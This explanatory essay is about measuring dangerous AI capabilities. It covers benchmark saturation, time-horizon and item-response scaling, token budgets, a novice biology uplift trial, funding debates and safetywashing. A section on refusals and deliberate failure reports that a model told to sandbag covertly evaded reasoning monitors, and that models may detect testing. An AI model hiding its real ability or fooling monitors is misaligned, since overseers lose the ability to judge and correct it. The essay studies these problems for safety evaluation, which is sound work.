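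The researchers measured each puzzle's difficulty by the time the first human team had needed to solve it in competition, which ranged from two minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. None of the eight models they tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could solve a puzzle without help if it had taken the first team more than eleven minutes. The researchers also divided each puzzle into smaller questions so that a model could earn partial credit. They planned for new tasks to be added as needed and intended the benchmark to stay relevant for years.

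Cybench was released in August 2024. When British and American government testers used it on OpenAI's o1 late that year, the models they compared still failed nearly all the puzzles that had taken people more than about 40 minutes. The test was working well then, since it separated models and left plenty of room for higher scores.

That room disappeared in little more than a year. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, released with the model in February, gives average success rates on 37 of the puzzles. The rates were 60 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 79 percent for Claude Opus 4.5, and 93 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic declared the benchmark saturated eighteen months after its publication.

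Two months later, Claude Mythos Preview solved all 35 puzzles Anthropic gave it, in all ten attempts at each. Anthropic no longer considered the benchmark informative enough about leading models. It had also found that its grader had marked some correct solutions wrong. *Section 3*, a summary of the same report, gives corrected scores of 89 percent for Opus 4.5 and 100 percent for Opus 4.6. The set of puzzles had changed slightly, so the old and new scores aren't strictly comparable. Even so, Opus 4.6 had probably reached the ceiling already, and the last few points of apparent progress came from fixing the grader.

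Some of the earlier rise in scores may come from memorized solutions. The researchers chose recent puzzles to limit contamination, and almost half came out after the training cutoffs of most of the models they tested. But they also published a working solution to every puzzle, and Opus 4.6's training data includes web pages collected up to May 2025, nine months after the solutions were published. Nobody has measured how much the published solutions helped.

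Memorization alone can't explain the progress, because Mythos Preview could also find and exploit unknown flaws in real software. In private tests by an outside partner, it was the first model to complete an attack on a simulated company network that would take an expert more than ten hours. It failed in another simulation, which used the kind of network that controls industrial equipment, and a perfect Cybench score doesn't reflect that difference.

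Anthropic dismissed other tests too soon. According to the forum post *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, the company said in its February report that current benchmarks could no longer measure progress in hacking. But Opus 4.6 solved only about two-thirds of CyberGym's tasks, and Mythos Preview scored 83 percent two months later, so the benchmark could still be used to distinguish the two models.

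Harder hacking tests have followed quickly. Stanford CRFM's *BountyBench* (2025) uses 25 real software systems whose owners pay for reports of flaws, so it can express an agent's success in dollars. The Stanford AI Lab reported that, in the first results, the agents about equally good at attack and defence scored 40 to 67.5 percent for exploiting a flaw and 45 to 60 percent for repairing one. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) describes a new test from the security laboratory Irregular and similar efforts by other companies. It also cites Stanford's annual AI Index, according to which tests meant to stay difficult for years now saturate in months. A later report from Anthropic compares its models on newer tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym, where Claude Mythos 5.1 clearly beat Claude Opus 5.

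### LAB-Bench: saturation one category at a time

LAB-Bench had over sixty times as many questions as Cybench, but size didn't save it. Its history is more uneven because it covers many kinds of laboratory work, and models mastered them at different speeds. Scores kept rising after the government tests of 2024. Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026), in *LABBench2*, report that models had come close to full marks or passed human level in several categories. One of these was a set of problems about planning how to copy and join pieces of DNA, which had been among the hardest at first. (The human scores in that category came with caveats of their own.)

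Questions that require searching a specialised biological database remained difficult. Models had little access to search tools when LAB-Bench came out, and even with them they still struggle to find the right record. An average over the whole benchmark would hide the fact that database questions are the only category that still separates models.

LABBench2 is the harder successor, with about 1,900 tasks. Most of its questions are not multiple choice. In the original, a model that had to interpret a graph received an image of it. In the new version, the model may have to find the graph in the whole paper, or find the paper itself given only the question. The DNA problems now require a complete laboratory procedure, which a program checks by simulating the result.

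The same models scored 26 to 46 percentage points lower on the new benchmark than on the old one. Part of that drop probably comes from removing the answer options. A model that can answer half the questions and guesses the rest from four options scores 62.5 percent on average, and it loses 12.5 points without the options. The rest of the drop comes from harder tasks, especially finding the right source. The models were from late 2025, so newer ones have probably regained some of those points.

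Akhtar and colleagues found that benchmarks with open-ended answers were about as saturated as those with fixed options. If that holds for biology, the new format lowered scores once but won't slow their later rise. The most realistic part of LABBench2 also has only 14 complete DNA procedures, so a score of 50 percent would have a margin of error of about 26 points.

### What still works when the best models reach the ceiling

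A saturated test can still measure weaker models. This matters most for *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't withdraw them if they turn out to be dangerous. Suppose an open-weight model reached 93 percent on Cybench in November 2026. It would be nine months behind Opus 4.6, which is roughly how long defenders had to prepare before anyone could download a model with the same skill. Small models that run on an ordinary computer can be tracked the same way. A saturated test is also good for checking the test setup, because if a leading model suddenly fails an easy task, the grader or scaffold is probably broken.

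To compare the leaders themselves, testers need a scale that extends beyond one benchmark. Human working time can provide one. Cybench's own Cybench leaderboard lists the hardest puzzle each model has solved, in terms of how long the first human team took. Researchers have since developed this idea into the *time horizon*, the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability. A common way to estimate it is to assume that the chance of success on a task that takes people *t* minutes is

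*P* = 1 / [1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ],

where *h* is the length at which the model succeeds half the time and *b* describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 60 minutes and *b* is 1, the model has an 80 percent chance on a 15-minute task and a 20 percent chance on a four-hour one. Its time horizon at 80 percent reliability is therefore 15 minutes.

Measuring tasks by how long they take humans lets different benchmarks share one scale. *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* combines five sets of tasks, the longest of which come from Cybench and take up to 25 hours. But the times aren't all measured the same way. Cybench's come from the fastest team in a competition, while those for another set, drawn from university contests, are estimates made with AI assistance. An ordinary security professional would probably need much longer than a winning team, so a task listed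 at one hour on one benchmark may be listed at half a day on another.

Time horizons can show how fast a skill is growing even after individual tests have saturated. In November 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that the horizon for hacking tasks, at 80 percent reliability, doubled about every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's article *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. The revision raises the implied annual growth in the horizon from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold.

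Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then went well beyond even the faster trend, but with very wide margins of error. This is another form of saturation. If a model solves every task, any sufficiently large value of *h* fits the results, and the tester learns only that the horizon is longer than the longest tasks. Extending the scale requires new tasks that take people days to complete, and people to time on them.

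### Linking many tests into one scale

Statisticians can also connect benchmarks through the models that have taken more than one of them. The usual method is *item response theory*, which examiners developed to compare students who sat different papers. In its simplest form, a model with capability *C* has an expected score on a benchmark with difficulty *D* of

*P* = 1 / [1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))],

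where *a* describes how strongly the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model scores 50 percent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty.

Suppose that *a* is 1 for two hacking tests, and that one model scores 88 percent on the easier test and 50 percent on the harder one. By the formula, the harder test is two units more difficult. An old model that scored 50 percent on the easier test has an ability equal to that test's difficulty, and a new model that scored 73 percent on the harder test is one unit above that test's difficulty. The new model is therefore three units ahead of the old one, although they took different tests. On the easier test, the new model would score about 95 percent, and its lead over the model that took both tests would be about 7 points, compared with 23 on the harder test.

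The Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied, applies this method to its benchmarks. On 11 November 2026, Epoch AI's newsletter put Fable 5.2 at a record 174, five points above the previous best, GPT-6 Astra. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so five points is worth about four months of progress at that rate. (An earlier Epoch article had GPT-6 Astra at 166 rather than 169. Such estimates can shift for existing models as results come in or the method changes.)

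Linked scales can reveal differences that saturated tests conceal. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* examined the argument that Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos Preview's hacking ability, because GPT-5.5 equalled it on a range of hacking tests. According to jc-aiwiki's notes on the article, Epoch AI combined about 15 such tests into a separate hacking index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90 percent interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was only two or three months ahead (1 to 5). The intervals overlap, so the size of the lead is uncertain. Many of the earlier comparisons had used tests on which both models scored near the ceiling, and some had used a weaker, early version of Mythos Preview.

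Linking cannot replace hard tests, though. In item response theory, the information that one question provides about a model's capability is proportional to *P*(1 − *P*), where *P* is the model's probability of answering correctly. This product is 0.25 when *P* is 50 percent and about 0.01 when *P* is 99 percent. A hundred questions that a model gets right 99 percent of the time therefore give about as much information as four that it gets right half the time.

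Anthropic ran into this limit with its own version of the index, which covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so the company could place the model only roughly. It estimated that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where in the series it looked for the change. It called the supply of sufficiently hard benchmarks a bottleneck.

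A scale like this also requires scores from the same models on old and new benchmarks, because otherwise the benchmarks can't be linked. Builders can get these scores by running several older models on a harder test when they release it, before developers withdraw those models from service. Laurent and colleagues ran the same models on LAB-Bench and LABBench2, and their results give a starting point for comparing biology scores from 2024 and 2026.

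## What a high or a low score can rule in or rule out

People who test for dangerous capabilities usually care less about which model is best than about whether any model could do serious harm. To *rule out* a danger, they need three premises:

- The model failed the task.
- Any model that could cause the harm would be able to do the task.
- The testers got the model to perform at full strength.

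If all three are true, the model can't cause the harm. To *rule in* a danger, testers need two:

- The model did the task.
- Any model that can do the task could also cause the harm outside the test.

Most tests can only help rule a danger out, and only when the model scores low. In its September 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic calls its tests of biological sequence design early indicators that are "necessary but insufficient". When a model passes such a test, or even saturates it, the result can't rule the danger in or out.

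Some invented numbers show how lopsided the evidence is. Suppose that a dangerous model would pass a test 98 percent of the time and a harmless one 60 percent of the time, and that testers start out thinking there is a 20 percent chance that a new model is dangerous. By Bayes' rule,

odds after the test = odds before × *P*(result if dangerous) / *P*(result if harmless).

If a model has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous, and 98 percent of dangerous models and 60 percent of harmless ones pass a test, a fail multiplies the odds of danger by 0.02/0.40 and cuts the chance to about 1 percent. A pass multiplies the odds by 0.98/0.60 and raises the chance to only 29 percent. If models improve until 95 percent of harmless ones pass, a pass leaves the chance almost unchanged. If harmless models still pass 60 percent of the time but poor testing makes dangerous ones fail 20 percent of the time,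 a fail lowers the chance to only 11 percent.

### Whether the task matches the harm

To test for biological weapons capability, developers have to use stand-in tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes four for Critical, the company's highest level of biological capability. In one, the model predicts how mutations change the activity of a well-studied human protein, using unpublished laboratory results. Open-ended design would be harder than this, so OpenAI believes a low score may indicate limited ability at the dangerous work. Astra scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60 and also fell short on the other three tests.

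The argument also depends on where the threshold is. For the three newest tests, OpenAI chose thresholds after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. It calls them preliminary and says setting them is difficult. A model that scores just under such a threshold is not much safer than one that scores just over it.

A proxy test can also produce both false passes and false fails. In one Anthropic test, models try to design DNA that would get past the safety checks of companies that make DNA to order. The automatic grader may reject approaches that could work and accept designs that would never produce a working virus, so neither a pass nor a fail is strong evidence of what a model can do. Anthropic plans to drop the test.

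### How much more a model can do with a larger budget

Testers often stop a model long before it has run out of useful things to try, because the *tokens* (word fragments) it reads and writes cost money. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured what models can do with more tokens. They gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI much higher token limits, automatically summarised earlier work so that the models could keep going, and let them submit answers repeatedly.

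| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain from the larger budget (points) | Gain from repeated submissions (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| TerminalBench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
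| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The two kinds of gain overlap, so they can't be added together. The FrontierMath figures come from only 12 problems, and the gains from larger budgets on the top two benchmarks varied widely between models. Repeated submissions also look better here than they would in practice, because the team counted a model's best answer. On HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one, so a user who can't tell the two apart would benefit little from the better answer.

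Feedback makes a large difference on some tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points with feedback on whether each answer was right, and 9 points without it. Hackers get this feedback as they work, whereas someone growing cells may wait days for it.

Larger token budgets do substantially raise scores on hacking tests. The AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security laboratory Irregular reported in March 2026 that models solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that a run at the higher limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At $10 a run, five attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost $5,000 per model, a small expense compared with the harm of wrongly declaring a model safe.

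The token limit also changes the estimated rate of progress. AISI had measured its 4.7-month doubling time for hacking skill with 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that with 50 million tokens, the trend over the past year is about 60 percent steeper, and the best models' time horizon at 80 percent reliability rises from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, because AISI's longest task takes people 12 hours. But a simulated attack that takes an expert about 20 hours also suggests that models can complete longer tasks with more tokens, since no model completed it with fewer than 30 million.

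Methods other than larger budgets can also get more out of a model. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 eight graded reports of an older model's attempts at an RNA design task, along with more time and tokens, and its results improved on every measure. The findings on scaffolds and further training that Coefficient Giving cited in 2025 concern GPT-4 and o1-preview, and are now mostly of historical interest.

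How can a tester know when the budget is large enough? McFadyen and colleagues look at the slope of the score at the limit:

*g* = [score at the full budget − score at half the budget] / log₁₀ 2.

If a model scores 40 percent with 25 million tokens and 43 percent with 50 million, *g* is 3/0.301, or about 10 points for each tenfold increase in budget. The team treats anything under 1 point as weak growth. All ten models it examined on AISI's set of hacking puzzles were above that at 50 million tokens, so their scores are lower limits on what they can do. A flat curve is more reassuring, but it may only reflect a bad scaffold. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's capabilities is a claim about one test set-up if it omits conditions such as token budget and scaffold.

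### Refusals, deliberate failure and awareness of the test

A model may also score low because it refuses to do the task. On a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions, GPT-6 Astra scored 48 percent, or 63 percent after OpenAI adjusted for refusals. Both scores are above OpenAI's threshold of 36 percent. If the threshold had been 50 percent, refusals alone would have made the model look safe.

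Developers usually deal with this by testing a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, but that version can also underperform. Anthropic's helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 occasionally still refused or underperformed on harmful biology tasks, and some of its weaknesses in scientific reasoning seemed worse than the final model's. Anthropic relied partly on these weaknesses to argue that Mythos 5.1 did not reach its higher biological threshold. It found similar weaknesses in the final model, but says the difference modestly reduces its confidence.

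Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is harder to rule out. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on tests without revealing it, OpenAI's monitors, which read the model's written reasoning, failed to catch it. This is evidence that Astra can sandbag, but not that it is inclined to, since it was following instructions. Anthropic's monitoring found no sandbagging by Mythos 5.1, but this is less reassuring because the model was among the best Anthropic had tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning.

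Models also sometimes detect that they are being tested, and may then behave better than they otherwise would. OpenAI tracks how often a model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored, and lists such awareness as a limitation of its tests of behaviour. Awareness matters less in a capability test, unless the model has some reason to fail.

Evaluators account for these problems by comparing versions with and without safeguards, reading the reasoning behind surprising failures, and examining the model's internal workings. Further training on the task can also recover hidden skills, as experiments with password-locked models showed. None of these methods is conclusive. OpenAI now wants auditing techniques that don't depend on written reasoning.

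### What developers did when the tests ran out

The most common response has been to treat a model as dangerous without proof that it is. In 2025, OpenAI treated its GPT-5 reasoning model as having High capability in biology and chemistry, the level below Critical. The same year, Anthropic turned on stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 although it was unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold for them, according to gentic.news.

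Anthropic still does this for its lower biological threshold, which covers helping people with basic technical training make a known weapon. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test, where experts average 0.22, and passed Anthropic's cutoff on two long virology tasks. Anthropic concluded only that the model may have crossed the threshold, and applied the corresponding safeguards.

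The company relied on human judgement for the higher threshold, which concerns replacing the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. It asked specialists to plan catastrophic scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning that the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists rated it as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. Because the ratings varied so widely, they could depend as much on which experts were chosen as on the model.

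In another, less reassuring exercise, five teams, each with both biologists and language-model experts, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. The graders couldn't reliably tell the plans of plant disease specialists from those of general microbiologists, and the best general team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. But every team used the model, so the exercise doesn't measure how much it helped.

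Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the higher threshold, citing the model's lack of original ideas, poor strategic judgement and errors that only an expert would notice. It still kept the wider restrictions on biology that it had introduced with the previous model. The gentic.news article argues that thresholds set at the final, catastrophic level create a bias towards "not crossed", and that intermediate warning levels would help. This bias exists if uncertain evidence counts as "not crossed", though here Anthropic's precautions went further than its verdict required.

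Anthropic has stopped running many of its task-based tests of automated AI research because recent models beat the best human scores. It now relies mainly on its staff's experience that the model can't replace senior researchers, and on internal measures of whether AI has doubled the pace of progress. It has redacted many of those measures, so outsiders can't check them. On a test of influence campaigns, Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds, but the company called the result inconclusive. The test appeared saturated, and its targets were simulated people.

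OpenAI went further with hacking and ruled the danger in. In July 2026 it had ruled out the Critical level for GPT-5.6 Sol, explaining that the model could find flaws and pieces of attacks but couldn't carry out complete attacks alone. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known browser flaws into working attacks. That score wasn't convincing in itself, because on one task Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw and succeeded by recalling a different one from its training data.

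OpenAI built a new version of the test from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. OpenAI also had its own experts and Irregular test the model, including on well-protected browsers and operating systems. Critical capability means, roughly, finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many such systems without human help. The gap between test and harm is small here, because an attack that works on a real, current browser in a laboratory would probably work on someone else's computer too.

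OpenAI still released Astra after the finding, with stronger safeguards. Before the release, it encrypted copies of the model, monitored its use inside the company and paused work that didn't meet the new rules.

Google DeepMind (2025) describes "early-warning" evaluations as one input to a broader judgement about a model's capabilities and whether the risk is acceptable. In April 2026 the company added "tracked" capability levels to its *Frontier Safety Framework*, including one that covers stealth and a model's awareness of its situation. An outside commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the change but objects that the framework still relies on internal judgement with little outside accountability. The same objection applies to much of what Anthropic now does.

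### A trial with 153 novices

Experiments with people can test something closer to the harm. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public one in a biology laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI tools, while the other 77 could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

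The participants worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in up to 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks modelled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus common in gene therapy. The participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each came from.

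Only 4 of the 77 people with AI models (5.2 percent) completed the three central tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6 percent). In the AI group, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent in the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis devised after the trial, the researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

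It would be a mistake to conclude that AI was no help. The team had expected 19 percent of the internet group to finish and 40 percent of the AI group. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from *p*₁ to *p*₂:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

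For a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 percent, *n* is about 320, roughly four times the size of the actual groups.

The trial doesn't fully satisfy the other premises either. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model, and both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model. Someone determined to build a weapon might put more effort into learning to use the models. On the other hand, the participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one process, so even a high success rate wouldn't have proved that novices could make a virus on their own. By the time the results appeared in February 2026, the developers had released stronger models.

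A cheaper design tests human participants without using a laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a study where ten people without scientific backgrounds worked through written biology questions over two months, while 47 others with technical training did programming tasks. Such a study can show whether novices get good answers from a model, but not whether they can apply those answers in a laboratory.

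To test hacking ability, AISI uses "expert probing", in which teams of security and AI specialists push a model as far as they can and record how little human help it needs. AISI's *Our Research Agenda* explains that quick automated tests often miss the upper limit of a model's ability, and that probing better imitates a sophisticated attacker. But probing requires scarce experts each time.

### Cheap screening and expensive proof

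Participants in the laboratory trial attended 37 sessions on average, or about 22,600 hours in total. At an assumed $25 an hour, their time would cost roughly $570,000, not counting staff, equipment or materials. An automated test that costs $5,000 to run is the better purchase as long as models fail it.

Suppose a full trial costs $1 million and ten new models come out. Running trials on all ten would cost $10 million. If a $5,000 screening test rules out the danger for eight of them, the total falls to about $2 million. But once every new model scores high on the screening test, it rules none of them out and saves nothing. Anthropic similarly skips trials for models that don't advance the state of the art, because the results are unlikely to change its assessment.

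A funder who buys only screening tests will therefore have no useful test left when the risk becomes serious. The more expensive study has to be ready before models pass the screening tests, since recruiting participants and fitting out a laboratory can take longer than the time between model releases. A funder could pay for a standing pool of participants, a laboratory on call and a protocol that ethics reviewers have already approved. In 2024, Anthropic named motivated participants and better tools for running trials as bottlenecks. A larger pilot would also be worth the money, because the 2025 trial's main weakness was a badly wrong guess about how many novices would succeed.

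The best use of money differs between fields. In hacking, a test can closely resemble the harm itself, so a funder can get strong evidence by paying for tests built on flaws in real software that aren't yet public, for expert testers, and for someone to report what the models find. These tests need regular replacement because they go out of date as the flaws become public. In biology, another set of questions that today's best models would pass adds little, and the money would do more good in trials with people.

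Grants for long tasks should also include money for running them. AISI estimates that an agent needs millions of tokens for a task that takes a person an hour, and billions for one that takes a week. A benchmark of week-long tasks without that budget will produce low scores, and nobody will be able to tell whether the models lacked the skill or ran out of tokens.

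## Whether paying for benchmarks speeds up AI capabilities, and who gains from them

A benchmark of week-long tasks could help a government see that AI agents are close to doing serious harm, but a developer could also use it to build a better agent. The developer could compare two versions of a model, read the transcripts to find out where the weaker one failed, and advertise the stronger one's score. The benchmark's funder could therefore help bring about dangerous agents sooner, even though it paid for the benchmark to detect them.

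According to *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark sets up an implicit competition among developers and also provides diagnostic information that can guide policy. Funders of dangerous-capability tests want the information without the competition, but competition is hard to prevent once the tasks are public.

A benchmark that speeds up capabilities can still be worth funding if it gives people more time to prepare. In an invented example, a dangerous capability would arrive in month 24, and without a good test people would see it coming only in month 21, leaving them three months. A benchmark that gave warning in month 17 but brought the capability forward by one month would leave them six. If it brought the capability forward by five months, they would have two. This calculation assumes that somebody uses the extra time.

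### What safety researchers told the funder

Open Philanthropy conceded in its 2023 request that new benchmarks might accelerate dangerous AI, but judged the benefits to be larger. Ajeya Cotra, who led the request, thought a benchmark might reveal commercial uses and attract investment, or help researchers improve their systems faster. She expected the work to bring superhuman AI closer. But she also thought better tests would convince people that such AI was near, if it was, and would let companies and governments tie precautions to measured capabilities.

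Cotra worried about the *unilateralist's curse*. When any one of several people could take an action alone, the person who most overestimates its benefits is likely to take it, even if most of the others think it harmful. So in September 2023, before launching the requests, she surveyed 47 relatively senior people who had worked full time for several years on reducing extreme risks from AI, and 30 replied. Eleven thought the requests would do more good than harm, 14 leaned that way, four had no idea and one leaned the other way. Even so, 11 of the 30 described their first instinct as torn.

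Most of the 47 people surveyed would have been in favour even if all 17 who didn't reply had been opposed (25 of 47, or 53 percent). The choice of people is a bigger weakness than the low response rate. Cotra picked them herself, though she tried to cover different schools of thought. She had a lot of influence over funding in their field, and the survey wasn't anonymous. A commenter argued that an independent party should have designed and run it. Cotra also told respondents to ignore opportunity cost, so a "yes" didn't mean they thought benchmarks were the best use of the money.

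Some respondents published their reasons. The AI researcher Jonathan Uesato was more confident about dangerous-capability evaluations than general ones, because they are easier to interpret and less directly useful for advancing AI. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought the answer depended on what the grants paid for. A $5 million training run on game environments seemed bad to him, but he thought some runs costing less than $1 million were probably good on balance.

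Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had no idea whether the requests would help. He thought evaluations might create a false sense of security, and he saw no workable plan for how people would respond if the tests revealed danger. His concerns have been only partly resolved since then. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards after finding that GPT-6 Astra had reached its Critical level for hacking, but it still released the model. Both OpenAI and Anthropic also slowed some of their training in 2026. According to Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, this followed a wave of incidents in which models had misbehaved. Real incidents seem to have influenced the companies at least as much as test scores did.

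### Grants to people who build agents

In 2024 a critic objected that two grants from the first round, meant to fund measurement, were going to people who advance capabilities. Karthik Narasimhan, who led the software-engineering benchmark at Princeton, describes his goal as building intelligent agents. Graham Neubig, who led the benchmark of web-based office work at Carnegie Mellon, co-founded All Hands AI, which was developing OpenDevin, an open-source programming agent.

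Open Philanthropy had expected some overlap between measuring agents and improving them, and allowed teams to make incidental improvements while producing baseline scores. In its webinar, a staff member said that most of the effort should go into measurement. One participant in the 2024 discussion suspected that the Carnegie Mellon grant was paying for OpenDevin directly. The public notice mentions only a benchmark, so that suspicion is based on Neubig's two roles.

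The commenter who replied most fully accepted that a grant can subsidise a researcher's other, possibly harmful work, but thought this less of a risk with benchmarks than with most grants, because a funder can tell whether the researcher delivered one. The commenter also argued that without a new benchmark, developers would mostly have aimed at other targets anyway, while the public would have lacked the information it provides. This commenter expected acceleration to become more dangerous as AI came closer to having major effects, and was mildly sceptical of the grants for a different reason, which was that many such projects are underwhelming. Another commenter thought that paying two respected academics might attract others to AI safety, and guessed that this would justify the cost if it brought in ten people but not if it brought in one.

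The substitution argument is strongest for commercially useful skills such as programming, where the case for outside funding is already weakest. Tests of weapons advice have few substitutes, but developers gain little from optimizing for them. Tests of automated AI research are the hardest case. Coefficient Giving put that skill on its 2025 list because it could speed up everything else, which also gives developers a strong reason to improve it.

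Funding a benchmark could speed up AI capabilities even if the grantee doesn't build agents. A benchmark team needs a good scaffold to avoid understating what models can do, and developers can copy that scaffold. The team can keep it private, but that makes the results harder to reproduce.

### Whether tests became targets

Developers keep their training data secret, so there is little direct evidence of how funded benchmarks affected research. Models improved quickly on Cybench and LAB-Bench, but they also improved on tests from other sources, so the rising scores don't settle whether the funded benchmarks sped up research. SWE-bench, which came out before the first grants, shows how central a public test can become. OpenAI paid to clean it up and used it to track progress, and several companies' models had memorised some of its solutions. It is still unclear whether models would have taken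 longer to become good programmers without it.

The acceleration objection also depends on what a model learns when a developer trains it for a test. If the model only memorises answers, the benchmark no longer measures its ability, but the funder hasn't sped up capabilities. If it gains real skill by practising on thousands of similar tasks, the objection applies in full.

A recent estimate suggests that such tuning may differ enough between companies to matter. METR calculated that Anthropic's models had been improving since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate, on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR offered two possible explanations: Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or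 its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. The second is only a hypothesis and does not identify which benchmarks the rivals used.

To measure how much benchmarks speed up AI progress, researchers would have to compare progress on skills that have a popular benchmark with progress on similar skills that don't. That is difficult because people tend to write benchmarks for skills that are already about to improve.

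### Safety tests that mostly track capability

Another complaint is that some benchmarks labeled "safety" mainly measure how capable a model is. A company could train a larger model and advertise its higher safety score as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues, most of whom worked at the Center for AI Safety, call this *safetywashing*, and in 2024 they tested how many benchmarks allowed it.

They collected 26 chat models' scores on twelve ordinary benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, and rescaled each benchmark to have the same average and spread. Let *B* be the table of rescaled scores, with one row for each model. The team then found *v*, the weighting of the twelve benchmarks along which the models differ most (the first principal component), and gave each model the capability score

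*c* = *Bv*.

This single number accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the table. The team then calculated the Spearman correlation between *c* and each safety benchmark. A Spearman correlation compares rankings. It is 1 if the models rank in the same order on capability and safety, and −1 if the order is reversed. The table gives some of the results.

| Benchmark | What a higher score means in the study | Correlation with capability |
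|---|---|---:|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers of the kind people prefer | 0.79 |
| GPQA | It answers doctoral-level science questions | 0.78 |
| CrowS-Pairs | It shows fewer social stereotypes | 0.29 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | It resists prompts designed to defeat its safety training | −0.31 |
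| Sycophancy | It doesn't repeat the answer the user wants | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

(GPQA is on the list because researchers use it to study how people could supervise a system that knows more than they do.) For comparison, the correlation between two ordinary capability benchmarks averaged 0.68. Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability. Ren and colleagues also found that verbal arguments about what a test ought to measure were a poor guide to the result.

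The choice of scoring rule can make the difference by itself. A *calibrated* model is right 70 percent of the time when it claims to be 70 percent sure. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, where lower is better. For a model that always states the same confidence *q* and is right with probability *p*, the study's formula comes to

(*p* − *q*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The first part of the Brier score is the calibration error, and the second depends only on accuracy. Suppose one model is right 60 percent of the time and always claims 60 percent. It is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.24. Another is right 95 percent of the time and always claims 85 percent. It is worse calibrated but gets a better (lower) score of about 0.06. Across language models, accuracy had a correlation of 0.96 with the Brier score and 0.20 with a measure of calibration error alone.

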